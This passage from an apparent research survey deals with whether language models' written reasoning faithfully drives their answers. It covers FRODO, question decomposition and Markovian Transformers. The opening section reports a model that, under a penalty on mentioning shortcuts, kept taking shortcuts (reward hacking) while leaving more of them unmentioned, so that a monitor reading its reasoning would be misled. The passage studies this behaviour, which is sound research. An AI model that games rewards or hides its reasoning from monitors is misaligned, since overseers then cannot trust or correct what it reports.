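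Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. Much of the drop in terminology may therefore have come from the model saying less about each shortcut it mentioned.

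Google then hid the reasoning from the penalty, and in a comparable run the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although there were only two runs. Anyone monitoring the first run by searching the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The figures don't show whether the reasoning still mediated the shortcuts. The model may have kept planning them in more neutral words, for example by writing "return the expected value" where it would once have called this a hack. The text would then still shape the solution, and a careful reader might notice. Alternatively, the model may have come to choose shortcuts without writing anything that led to them. Researchers could test this by replacing the reasoning that preceded unmentioned shortcuts with reasoning from honest solutions to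 the same tasks. The shortcuts would disappear if they depended on the written reasoning and persist if the model chose them some other way.

### Training a model to follow its reasoning

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured mediation using pairs of similar questions, such as whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan and whether Poseidon is similar to Neptune. They recorded how much accuracy a model lost when they swapped only the reasoning (the indirect effect) or only the question (the direct effect). On a set of school mathematics problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56 percentage points and a direct effect of 1, while GPT-4 had 21 and 30. ChatGPT's answers depended almost entirely on the reasoning, while GPT-4's depended more on the question than on the reasoning.

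Both models are old. The swap also creates a mismatch that wouldn't occur in ordinary use. A model given a question about Vulcan followed by reasoning about Neptune may detect the error and start again. Its small indirect effect would then reflect an appropriate response to mismatched text, and its answer might still depend on reasoning that fits the question.

To strengthen the indirect effect, Paul and colleagues developed FRODO, a method for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. One model learns to write correct reasoning, and a second learns to answer from the question and the reasoning together. The second model's training has three parts:

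1. With correct reasoning, it should give the correct answer.
2. With altered reasoning, it should give the different answer to which that reasoning leads.
3. The score of the correct answer should be clearly higher with correct reasoning than with altered reasoning.

Because the question stays the same in the first two parts, the model can't satisfy both by ignoring the reasoning. The third part directly rewards a larger indirect effect. CCW-Net did the same for concepts two years later. Compared with ordinary training, FRODO raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points, and by 2.6 on unfamiliar test sets. The model also changed its answer 4.5% more reliably when the reasoning changed.

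FRODO encourages mediation but doesn't guarantee it, because the second model still reads the question and can answer from it directly. It also teaches the model to follow reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, which conflicts with newer reasoning models' ability to recover from mistakes. A model that always followed its written reasoning would carry every error into its answer, unless it first corrected the error in the text.

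### Answering from the reasoning alone

Designers can also restrict what the model sees when it answers. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 paper, compares ordinary reasoning with a method that splits a question into smaller ones and answers each separately. Mistakes inserted into the reasoning changed the final answer more often with the second method. Lyu and colleagues went further and had a model translate the question into a program, which a computer then runs to get the answer. The model can then affect the answer only through the program, but many questions can't be expressed as programs.

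Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, do something similar with ordinary language. Their model reads the question and writes a limited amount of reasoning. The question is then absent when the same model predicts the answer, so it has only the reasoning to work from. The training reward is

ln π(answer | reasoning) − ln π′(answer | reasoning′),

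where π is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and the primes refer to the model before training. The reward is high if the new reasoning makes the correct answer more likely than the old reasoning did. A further penalty keeps the text close to what the original model would write.

The table compares this design with a similarly trained model that can still see the question.

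| Task | Before training | Trained, sees the question | Trained, sees only the reasoning | Cost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | 6.2 |
| word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | 1.0 |
| arithmetic | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | −1.0 |
| harder school science (ARC) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | −1.3 |
| exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | 13.2 |

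The average drop in score is 3.6 points, but it varies widely. The drop on MMLU may be large because the reasoning has to repeat whatever the model needs from the question and its four answer options.

When a model answers from its written reasoning without seeing the question, the question's direct effect on the answer is exactly zero, as in a concept bottleneck. When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the reasoning in such models, the probability of the correct answer fell further than in models that could still see the question. But the text can carry information beyond its apparent meaning, just as a concept's slot can leak extra information. The model might also copy the question into its reasoning and solve it only when it answers, or work out the answer silently and write it down with an irrelevant explanation.

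Viteri and colleagues argue that hard problems discourage a model from answering without using its written reasoning, because it can't solve them just by reading the question. They also found that Llama's reasoning helped other models predict the answers, including the much weaker GPT-2. This makes it unlikely that the reasoning is in a code only Llama can read. It doesn't rule out reasoning that simply states the answer, since GPT-2 could copy that too.
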